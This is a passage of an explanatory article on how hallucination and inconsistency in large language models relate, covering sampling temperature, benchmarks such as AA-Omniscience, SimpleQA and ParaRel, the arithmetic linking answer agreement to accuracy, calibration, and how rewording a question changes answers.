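# Hallucination and inconsistency in large language models: how they relate and why they are studied apart

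## Being wrong and being inconsistent

A large language model hallucinates when it presents a false statement as fact. It is inconsistent when it gives different answers to the same question, whether the question is repeated or reworded. Both faults make a model hard to rely on. If they are really the same fault, asking a question several times is a way to check the answer, and training a model to be consistent should also make it more truthful. But if they are separate, a model could become perfectly consistent without becoming any more accurate.

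A small test shows both faults together. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of first author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew them. In three attempts in May 2025, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The answers disagreed with one another, and all three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

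Each of these replies is false, so each is a hallucination. They also disagree, and since a person has only one birthday, a reader who doesn't know the true date can still tell that at least one reply is wrong. If the model had answered 15 June all three times, the answer would have been just as false, but repeating the question would not have revealed the error.

### How one answer comes out of many

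A language model gives each possible answer to a question some probability. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that mean the same thing. For the birthday prompt, DeepSeek-V3 has some probability of answering 15 June, some of answering 1 January, and so on for every other date.

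What a user sees depends on how the software picks from these probabilities. The usual control is a number called the temperature, T. The software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Say that the next token settles the answer, and that the model gives "June" 60% and "July" 40%. At a temperature of 1 those are the odds. At 0.5 the software squares both figures, and after rescaling "June" comes out about 69% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, "June" comes out always. This limit is greedy decoding: the software takes the likeliest token at every step. (Commercial services can vary slightly even then, because of rounding differences in parallel computation.)

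Greedy decoding removes the variation without adding any knowledge. If the most likely month is wrong, the model will give that wrong answer every time.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Chance affects each step of that reasoning, so two runs can diverge long before either reaches an answer.

A second language model now usually marks a model's answers to short factual questions by comparing them with reference answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test marked this way, with 6,000 difficult questions from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain of the value, the question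 counts as not attempted, which is more commonly called an abstention. The model is told to answer only if it is confident, and that no answer is better than a wrong one.

### Hallucination and faithfulness errors

Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which is close to the definition above. Much of the literature uses a broader definition. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, distinguish factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the user's input or with the rest of the reply. "Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone" is a factuality hallucination. Their example of a faithfulness hallucination is a summary that places the Nile's origin in the mountain ranges of central Africa, when the passage being summarized places it in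 the Great Lakes region of central Africa.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. A faithfulness error is output that contradicts or adds to a source the model was given, whether or not the output is true. If a summary of the Nile passage added a true statement about Cairo, it would be unfaithful, because the passage doesn't mention Cairo. If the passage wrongly put the source of the Nile in the Alps, a faithful summary would repeat the mistake.

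Oddly, the wide definition also includes replies that say nothing false. In one of the survey's examples, a model is told to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and instead replies that the capital of France is Paris. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a project to train hallucination detectors, goes further and lists eleven types of hallucination, including omitting details from a source and repeating text needlessly. A link between inconsistency and all these kinds of error together would be hard to interpret. For the question of truth, the link that matters is between inconsistency and false statements.

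Some answers are both inconsistent and false. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten independent trials it answered "2" or "3", but the correct answer is 1. They class this as a conflict with the prompt, because the prompt contains the word. The answers are also false, which makes them hallucinations in the narrow sense.

### How often leading models state falsehoods

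These tests used models from early 2025, and they illustrate a fault without measuring how common it is. The developer of AA-Omniscience keeps a running table of results for models from late 2026. Two of its figures are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The benchmark's hallucination rate measures how often a model gives an incorrect answer when it lacks the correct one. It is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, so partial answers and abstentions lower it.

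Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in early December 2026, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the model answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. When they did not answer correctly, they nearly always abstained or gave a partial answer.

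A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows much. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate on an older set of *AA-Omniscience* questions from Artificial Analysis, at 1%. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. A new model can also know more without guessing less, or the reverse. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its accuracy at 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. But the newer model attempted 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5, and the two changes cancelled out in the net score.

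Scores have still risen steeply over a year. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that only three of 36 models gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high setting, had the highest accuracy, 39%, but a hallucination rate of 81%. The company behind the test has since cut it to 3,000 questions, so the old and new scores are not directly comparable. But the cut removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new set, so an easier test does not explain Fable 5.2's lead over the 2025 models.

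The questions are deliberately hard, and the models answer them without web search, so these percentages don't measure the share of falsehoods in ordinary conversation.

The benchmark asks a model each question only once, which is a more basic limit for studying the link with inconsistency. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the temperature at 0 for models that answer directly and at 0.6 for models that reason first, unless the model's maker recommends another value. A reasoning model's grade on each question therefore depends on a single random draw. Jackson and colleagues defend the single pass by reporting that, for a sample of models, each model's overall score had a standard deviation below 0.005 over ten repetitions.

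That is good evidence that the ranking is stable, but much weaker evidence that the answers are. A model that gave a different wrong birthday on every run would be graded "incorrect" every time, so its score would not change. The table therefore cannot show how often Fable 5.2 would repeat the same wrong answers on the 12% of questions it got wrong.

### Two kinds of consistency

Checking whether a model is consistent requires asking it again, which can be done in two ways. Resampling consistency is how often a model gives an answer with the same meaning when asked the identical question again with random sampling. Paraphrase consistency is how often it does so when the question is reworded without changing what it asks. In *Consistency in Language Models*, a survey of work from 2019 to 2025, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) report that paraphrase consistency, which many authors call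 semantic consistency, is among the most frequently used notions in the field. They write it as f(X) = f(Y) whenever X and Y mean the same.

Temperature affects the two kinds of consistency differently. Under greedy decoding (temperature zero), resampling consistency is close to perfect for any model, because the software picks the most likely token at each step. A resampling score therefore means little unless the temperature is reported with it. Rewording the question changes the probabilities themselves, so even at temperature zero a model can give one date for "When was Kalai born?" and another for "What is Kalai's date of birth?" every time.

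Judging whether two answers, or two wordings of a question, are "the same in meaning" takes some care. "3 July" and "July 3rd" are the same answer, but whether "25" and "24.8" are depends on the precision the question asked for. Rewording a question without changing its meaning can also be hard. While building their benchmark, Jackson and colleagues changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into a question about a 2020 Privy Council case. The original question has many right answers, so a model that named a different case each time might never be wrong. A change of answer indicates a fault only when the question has a single right answer.

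"Consistency" also has at least three other meanings in this literature, and each of them invites confusion.

In summarization research, "factual consistency" means agreement with the source text, or the absence of faithfulness errors. A reader can judge it from a single output.

Logical consistency concerns whether different statements are logically compatible, whereas the two kinds above concern repeated answers to one question. Novikova and colleagues list several varieties, including the requirement that a model which accepts a claim should reject its negation. The statements can appear in the same reply. Huang and colleagues describe a model that solves 2x + 3 = 11, correctly reaches 2x = 8, and then concludes that x = 3. They classify this as hallucination, while others would classify it as inconsistency.

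"Self-consistency" is also the name of a technique for producing an answer. The user samples many chains of reasoning for one problem and keeps the most common final answer. An answer chosen this way may have the support of only a plurality of the chains, so the name doesn't indicate how much they agreed.

Because the terms are used in so many ways, it is easy to settle how the two faults relate by definition. *Taxonomy of LLM Consistency Issues*, an online survey, lists hallucination as a form of inconsistency, on the grounds that a model that hallucinates 20% of the time on a topic is unreliable even if its other answers are right. It also excludes plain inaccuracy from its scope because "a model can be consistently wrong". These two positions seem incompatible. A wrong answer that a model states as fact every time, however the question is worded, is clearly a hallucination, yet it is consistent.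 Novikova and colleagues also note that a model may be internally consistent but factually incorrect.

### Right or wrong, stable or unstable

An answer can be right or wrong, and it can stay the same or change when someone repeats or rewords the question, which gives four combinations.

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Paris" as the capital of France, in every sample and under every wording | "Canberra" when the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", but "Sydney" when it is "Which city is Australia's capital?" The first answer is right, under that wording only |
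| Wrong | "Thomas Edison" as the inventor of the telephone, in every sample and under every wording | 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January as Adam Kalai's birthday |

Only the birthday is a record of what a model did over repeated trials. The other three entries are illustrations.

If every answer fell into the top left or bottom right cell, measuring one fault would also measure the other. Answers in the other two cells have only one of the faults, so a test for the other fault misses them. A tester who asked about Australia once, in the first wording, would mark the model correct and not learn that its answer changes with the wording. The answer about Edison is wrong but stays the same, so a tester who looked only for changes would find no problem with it.

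Real cases don't fit the table so neatly, because stability comes in degrees. In the letter-counting test, DeepSeek-V3 was wrong in all ten trials but gave only two different numbers. If it was equally likely to give either one, two of its replies would match about half the time, and the error could be classed as stable or unstable. Any study that sorts answers into four boxes has to choose a cutoff for stability, and the number of answers in each box depends on that choice.

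Abstentions fit none of these categories. A model that abstains on a question every time is consistent, but neither right nor wrong. If a model gives "15 June" on Monday and "I don't know" on Tuesday, researchers have to decide whether that counts as a change of answer. The choice matters more as models abstain more, and according to the figures above, Gemini 4 abstains often.

### Three readings of "the same failure"

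The claim that hallucination and inconsistency are the same failure has several possible interpretations, and evidence for one interpretation may not support another.

A single stable false answer is enough to refute the strict rule that all false answers are unstable and all unstable answers are false, and I doubt that many researchers would defend that rule. A looser claim, that stable false answers and unstable true ones are rare, has to be tested by counting them. The count could differ between a 2023 model and a 2026 model, which is one reason to check which models each result comes from.

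A more modest claim is that unstable answers are wrong more often than stable ones, with plenty of exceptions both ways. Within a single model, the questions that draw varying answers may be the ones it tends to get wrong, which would be enough to flag suspect answers for a human to check. Across models, the more consistent ones may also be the more accurate, which would help someone choose between them. Neither pattern guarantees the other. Lowering the temperature makes any model more consistent from sample to sample, but not necessarily more accurate.

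Hallucination and inconsistency may share a cause. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination largely to guessing. A model that has not learned someone's birthday but guesses anyway may spread its probability over many dates, so that most of its sampled answers are false and few of them agree. The same gap in knowledge would then produce both faults. They could share this cause even if they rarely occurred together, because each may also have other causes. A mistake that is common in the training text could make a model repeat the same wrong answer, and sensitivity to wording could change an answer that the model usually gets right.

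A correlation between inconsistency and error cannot establish that they share a cause in the model. Badly worded questions, for instance, could make answers both vary and miss the reference answer, so the two measures would correlate because of a defect in the test. Changing one fault and measuring the other gives better evidence. For example, researchers could train a model until its answers stop varying, then count how many are still false.

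## What agreement between answers says about their truth

For a question with a single right answer, the relation between accuracy and consistency follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model answers X 60% of the time, Y 20% and Z 20%. Two answers drawn at random are both X with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, both Y with probability 0.04 and both Z with probability 0.04. The agreement rate, the probability that the two answers have the same meaning, is the sum of these, 0.44. In general, the agreement rate, c, is the sum of the squared shares of all the answers. Accuracy, a, is the right answer's share, which is zero if the model never gives that answer.

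### A ceiling but no floor

No term in the sum c is negative, and one of them is a², so a² cannot exceed c and a is at most √c. In the example, the model gives the right answer at most 66% of the time, and a reader can work that out without knowing which of X, Y and Z is right.

A second limit follows because at least one answer in every conflicting pair must be wrong. Conflicting pairs make up 1 − c of all pairs. A single answer is wrong with probability 1 − a, so the chance that at least one of two is wrong is no more than 2(1 − a). The error rate is therefore at least (1 − c)/2. In the example that minimum is 28%, which would allow an accuracy of up to 72%.

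For repeated samples of one question, this second limit is never tighter than the first, but it also holds when the two answers come from different sources, such as two wordings of a question. If a model always answers "Canberra" to one wording and "Sydney" to the other, the two answers never agree, so the average error rate over the two wordings must be at least one half. The first limit, the square-root rule, would wrongly imply that the model is never right.

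The first limit also implies that an accurate model must be fairly consistent. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, its agreement rate on that question must be at least 0.81.

A consistent model need not be accurate at all. If a model gives answers X, Y and Z 60, 20 and 20 percent of the time, its accuracy a is 0.6 if X is right, 0.2 if Y or Z is, and 0 if none of them is. The agreement rate c is 0.44 in every case. Even at c = 1, where every answer is the same, a can be 0. Other measures of spread don't determine accuracy either. Semantic entropy, for example, is zero whenever all the answers mean the same, whether or not they are right. In DeepSeek-V3's letter-counting test, both of the model's answers were wrong, but an even split between them would have put the ceiling on its accuracy at 71%.

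The ceiling that agreement sets on accuracy also becomes less informative as models become more consistent. An agreement rate of 0.5 means accuracy is at most 71%, but a rate of 0.9 means only that it is at most 95%.

With few samples, c is best estimated by the fraction of answer pairs that match. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, so none of the three pairs match and the estimate is 0. Summing the squares of the observed shares would give one third, because that method also compares each answer with itself.

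Abstentions matter more, because if "I don't know" counts as an answer, a model that answers correctly half the time and otherwise abstains has an agreement rate of 0.5 but never states a falsehood. The limits then apply to how often the model fails to give the right answer. Setting a minimum on hallucination requires dropping the abstentions and calculating c from the remaining answers.

### How calibration closes the gap

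A model's agreement rate, the probability that two sampled answers to the same question match, equals its accuracy if its answer frequencies are calibrated, meaning that an answer it gives with share s is right with frequency s. For example, suppose a calibrated model gives three answers to each of a hundred questions, with shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent. The most common answer is right on 70 of the questions, the second on 20 and the third on 10. A single sampled answer is therefore right with an average probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54, and two sampled answers match with the same probability. Someone without an answer key could therefore estimate the model's accuracy well by asking each question twice and counting the matches.

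This equality holds across the hundred questions together, but not for any single question. On each question the agreement rate is 0.54, while the model's accuracy is 0.7, 0.2 or 0.1. If a model is calibrated, its agreement rate therefore indicates how many of its answers are wrong, but not which ones.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved the general result in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*. They started from a puzzling observation that two copies of an image classifier, trained with different random seeds, disagree on new images about as often as either copy is wrong. In principle, the copies could disagree at any rate from zero to twice their average error. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, networks that differed only in the order of their training images had an average error of 33.5% and disagreed on 30.2% of images. Networks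 that differed in both their training images and their starting values had an average error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8%.

The proof is short when there are only two labels. On images that a share q of the trained networks label "cat" and the rest label "dog", two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). If the networks are calibrated as a group, a share q of these images really are cats, and a random network mislabels each of them with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q are dogs, and a random network mislabels each of them with probability q. The error rate is therefore also 2q(1 − q). The two rates are equal for every value of q, so they are equal over the whole collection of images.

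The true label behaves like one more draw from the same distribution, so on average the networks disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the truth. The source of the randomness doesn't matter. Jiang and colleagues note that the theorem also covers two samples from a single calibrated model, as when a language model answers the same question twice. When calibration is imperfect, the difference between the disagreement rate and the error rate is at most their measure of the calibration error.

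A year later, Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, gave a simpler proof and objected to the use of the result. They point out that the disagreement rate is just the error rate that the model's own probabilities predict. To know whether that prediction is accurate on a new set of questions, one must check the model's calibration there, which requires the right answers, and with those one can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their caveats.

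The circularity would do little harm if calibration were stable, so Kirsch and Gal tested its stability with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse still on images from a partly different source. Calibration is thus least dependable on hard or unfamiliar inputs, where an estimate of the error would be most useful. In the same experiments, error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. Disagreement therefore remains useful as a rough signal of error, but the objection undermines the guarantee that the two are equal.

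Kirsch and Gal also stress that calibrating only the top answer is not enough for the theorem to hold. Suppose that in the example above the most common answer is right on 70 of the hundred questions, but on the other 30 the right answer is one the model never gives. The top answer is still perfectly calibrated and the agreement rate is still 0.54, but the accuracy of a sampled answer falls to 0.49. The difference is small here, but it matters because the main tests of language models check only the top answer.

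### Whether language models are calibrated

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) ran an early large test. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each written to have one indisputable answer. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The researchers put each question to four OpenAI models 100 times at a temperature of 1, took the most frequent answer and checked how often it was right. For all four models, the more frequent this answer was, the more likely it was to be right. o1-preview was the best calibrated, with the frequency of its answers roughly equal to their accuracy. GPT-4o was better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview better than o1-mini.

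Answers were grouped by matching their text, so two phrasings of one date could count as different answers and make a model look less consistent than it was. The models are now two years old, so the result is best read as a description of models from that time.

Pretraining gives a reason to expect at least some language models to be calibrated, since it trains them to assign high probability to the text that comes next. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider a model that puts 70% of its probability on its top answer across a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from those answers would improve its predictions, and training should make such an easy improvement. But it can do so only if the model can estimate, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed. A model that reasons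 at length usually cannot, because its answer depends on reasoning it has not yet written.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers per question, and the results largely matched this account. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even the smallest ones. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident, meaning that their top answer was right less often than its frequency among the samples implied. In one family of models built on Mistral 7B, fine-tuning on example answers harmed calibration only a little, while later training on preferences between answers harmed it much more.

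Reasoning before answering sometimes made agreement between answers understate their accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, the most common answer from base models that reasoned first was almost always right, even though it often had only a weak plurality of the samples. Rejecting answers with low agreement would therefore have discarded many correct ones.

Commercial chat models have all had further training, so this account gives little reason to expect them to be calibrated. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, sampling 50 answers per question. They used GPT-5.4 to group the answers by meaning, which avoids the text-matching problem. The questions came from SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam, which is expert-level, and PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things.

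The table shows their results on the first two. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the most common answer was correct. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted questions into ten bins by the share of answers that matched the most common one. They then averaged the gap between this share and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of questions, so perfect calibration would give an error of zero.

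| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA calibration error | Humanity's Last Exam accuracy | Humanity's Last Exam calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.18 | 10.1% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.35 | 20.5% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.17 | 15.1% | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 22.9% | 0.35 | 6.9% | 0.58 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.51 | 5.3% | 0.67 |

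These errors are large. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's most common answer made up 83.5% of its samples on average but was right only 48.2% of the time. Sampling noise explains little of this. Picking the most common answer and measuring its share on the same samples slightly exaggerates the share, so the table uses the figures Wang and colleagues got by picking the answer on half the samples and measuring its share on the other half. For Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, this lowered the calibration error by less than 0.01.

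Repeated abstention, which is not hallucination, may also explain some of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6. The study grades answers only as right or not right, so unless the researchers removed abstentions first, a model that replied "I don't know" 50 times would count as perfectly consistent and always wrong. In the original SimpleQA tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35% of questions unattempted, compared with 1% for GPT-4o.

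Wang and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. In 12 of 15 comparisons, the stated confidence was further from the model's accuracy than the answer frequencies were. Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA was an exception, with an error of 0.20.

Frequency can still be informative when calibration error is high. If every answer were right half as often as its frequency implied, the calibration error would be large, but frequent answers would still be right more often than rare ones. These results do show that accuracy can't be read directly from agreement, at least for these five models on hard questions. All five are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

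Multiple-choice tests show a similar gap between agreement and accuracy. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, even where its agreement was above 0.8. Models can also agree on an option's letter rather than its content. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), researchers shuffled the options on 48 GPQA-Diamond questions, and GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer, judged by content, on only 56% of them, so part of its apparent consistency came from the options' positions in the list.

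### Error as bias plus variance

Statisticians divide a model's error into variance, the scatter of its answers around their own average, and bias, the distance from that average to the truth. A marksman whose shots cluster tightly in the wrong place has low variance but high bias.

To apply this to answers in words, write each answer as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the answer given. The average of many such lists is the list of shares. The mean squared distance from the samples to this average, which is the variance, works out at 1 − c. The squared distance from the average to the right answer, which is the squared bias, is 1 − 2a + c. Together they make 2(1 − a), twice the error rate. Halving everything gives

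error rate = (1 − c)/2 + (1 − 2a + c)/2.

The first term is the minimum error rate derived earlier. Disagreement determines the variance part of the error exactly but gives no information about the bias part, which cannot be negative. For the model that gives its three answers 60, 20 and 20 percent of the time, how the error divides between variance and bias depends on which answer is right.

| Right answer | Error rate | From variance | From bias | Variance as a share of error |
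|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (60%) | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 70% |
| Y or Z (20% each) | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 35% |
| None of the three | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 28% |

The split also shows when a majority vote will help. If X is right, a vote over many samples will nearly always pick it, raising accuracy from 60% to almost 100%. If Y is right, a single sample has a 20% chance of being correct, but a vote over many samples has almost none. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents this second case, where more samples reinforce a wrong majority. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* cites results from Bahuguna in which voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of GPQA-Diamond problems for one model and 65.7% for another.

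In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied which part of the error dominates in practice. They were interested in whether future AI systems might fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically, but their measurements are also relevant to ordinary mistakes. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025, on GPQA, the general-knowledge exam MMLU, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. They took at least 30 samples per question and calculated what share of the total error was variance.

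Hägele and colleagues estimated the difficulty of MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the errors as model size increased. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or grew because variance fell more slowly with size than bias did, though they call this trend noisy. If the pattern holds more widely, asking a question again would catch a smaller share of larger models' mistakes on easy questions, where users are perhaps least likely to check.

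Reasoning length had a stronger effect than model size. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that drew longer reasoning. This also held within individual questions. When the researchers split the samples for each GPQA question at the median length, variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both halves. Averaging several o4-mini responses to a question reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of responses and left bias unchanged, as the theory predicts.

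These figures only approximate 1 − c. For the multiple-choice results in the main text, the commercial models gave a probability for each option instead of choosing one, and the main measure was a logarithmic version of the split, though the version used above gave similar results. The researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so their variance reflects both resampling and changes to the prompt.

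*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* seems to contradict Hägele and colleagues, since its main finding is that reasoning makes errors more consistent. The two results may be compatible. A model that reasons could repeat its mistakes more than one that answers at once, even if its answers vary more after its longest chains of reasoning than after shorter ones. Hägele and colleagues found some support for this when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, rather than comparing chains that happened to run long. Variance's share of the error then fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

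## How answers change when a factual question is reworded

Most of the results so far come from asking a model the identical question many times. In ordinary use, different people ask for the same fact in different words, so paraphrase consistency is the kind that matters to them. To measure it, researchers write several wordings of a question, check that they all ask for the same thing, and count how often the model's answers match. They usually use greedy decoding so that random sampling cannot explain a change in the answer.

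A test that compares a model's answers to different wordings of a factual question wrongly finds inconsistency if a rewording changes the question's meaning, or if the scoring method treats two forms of the same answer as different.

### ParaRel

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced ParaRel, an early benchmark for factual consistency, in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, models from 2018 and 2019 that predict a missing word, so each test item is a sentence with a blank rather than a question. A consistent model should complete "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" with the same television network.

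ParaRel has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker. Elazar and colleagues took patterns from earlier collections, searched Wikipedia for more and wrote some themselves. Two other experts corrected the list and threw out any pattern they could not agree on. Graduate students then checked a sample and accepted 95.5% of the paraphrases. For the consistency score, the researchers kept only the 31 relations in which each subject has one right answer, which excluded relations such as "shares a border with". They also restricted each model to a list of possible answers for the relation, so that it could not complete "Homeland premiered on" with "television".

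BERT-large's answers include real examples of all four combinations of right or wrong, stable or unstable.

| Fact | Answers under three wordings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Wales | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | Right and stable |
| Birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | Right under one wording only |
| Maker of Yahoo! Messenger | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | Wrong and stable |
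| Maker of iCloud | Microsoft, Google, Sony | Wrong and unstable |

Across all relations, BERT-large gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1% of pairs. It got 48.1% of facts right under a standard wording, but only 29.5% right under every wording. Consistency varied widely by relation, from 92% for capital cities to 44% for owners. For comparison, a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation, whatever the subject, was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

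Elazar and colleagues also split the facts by whether BERT-large ever got them right. The answers matched in 65.2% of pairs for facts it got right under at least one wording, and in 48.1% for facts it got wrong under every wording. Part of this difference arises because right answers always match one another. The 48.1% is more informative, because it means that nearly half of those pairs contained the same wrong answer twice. Such matches are likelier with the short lists of possible answers used here than in free text, but many of BERT-large's errors stayed the same when the question was reworded.

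Models trained on more text were more accurate but not always more consistent. Across four versions of RoBERTa, trained on between one million and one billion tokens, accuracy rose steadily from 11.2% to 38.0%. But the version trained on one million tokens was more consistent (37.1%) than those trained on ten million (29.8%) or a hundred million (31.5%). It also had far fewer parameters than the others, so the amount of text may not be the cause. Consistency was also considerably lower outside English in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022), which extends ParaRel to 45 languages.

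### Checked rewordings and written answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that write their own replies to questions rather than fill in a blank from a short list. Four were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and the other nine were open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All 13 date from 2025 or earlier, so the results have yet to be checked on the leading models of 2026.

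The questions came from four benchmarks: SimpleQA, TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions), the school mathematics set GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question several times, with instructions such as reordering the clauses or making the tone more formal. The researchers discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether each remaining version asked for exactly the same information, and a separate model checked that the original and the new version each implied the other. People reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

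Every model answered with deterministic decoding. For the two factual benchmarks, four of the 13 models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3 8B) also labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. A label counted only if at least three of the four, including both OpenAI models, agreed on it.

The table shows some of the SimpleQA results. "Label changed" is the share of questions whose label under the original wording differed from the most common label across the rewordings. Faghih and colleagues call this the mismatch rate.

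| Model | Right on original | Right by majority of rewordings | Label changed | Right on at least one rewording | Right on every rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 16.3% | 19.1% | 31.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7% | 15.1% | 6.9% | 22.5% | 8.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.1% | 6.8% | 21.8% | 14.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.2% | 3.5% | 15.0% | 8.7% | 1.6% |

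### How the changes cancel out

GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly moved, going from 38.3% to 38.4%. Someone who looked only at those two numbers would conclude that wording makes no difference to it. But 13.9% of the questions changed label, and 29.7% drew at least two different labels somewhere among their wordings. (A breakdown in the paper's appendix implies a higher figure, about 39%, so 29.7% is the more cautious of the two.)

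The two accuracy figures are close because gains and losses offset each other. Of the questions that GPT-4.1 got right in the original wording, 11.3% were no longer right by majority vote. Of the rest, 7.2% became right. The second percentage is smaller but applies to more questions, so in a set of 1,040, about 45 right answers were lost and 46 gained. About 54 more answers changed between incorrect and not attempted, which does not affect accuracy.

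Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA is a more extreme case. It scored 16.9% both on the original wording and by majority vote, even though 23.1% of its labels changed.

GPT-4.1's labels changed less often on benchmarks where it was more accurate. They changed on 9.1% of TruthfulQA questions, 4.9% of MATH-500 questions and 3.1% of GSM8K questions. Part of this pattern is inevitable, since an accurate model must also be fairly consistent.

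Models may have seen public benchmarks during training, and could then do well only on the exact wording they memorized. Faghih and colleagues argue that memorization cannot fully explain why answers change, because rewording also turns wrong answers into right ones. GPT-4.1 gained about as many right answers as it lost, which supports their argument. The evidence from GPT-4o is less clear. It lost right answers on about 6.3% of all questions and gained them on about 2.9%, so memorization could explain more of its changes.

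GPT-4o also declined more questions when they were reworded. It declined 55.8% in their original wording and 65.6% by majority vote over the rewordings, while its wrong answers fell from 24.4% to 18.1%. For some questions, then, whether GPT-4o hallucinated or abstained depended on the wording.

### What three labels cannot show

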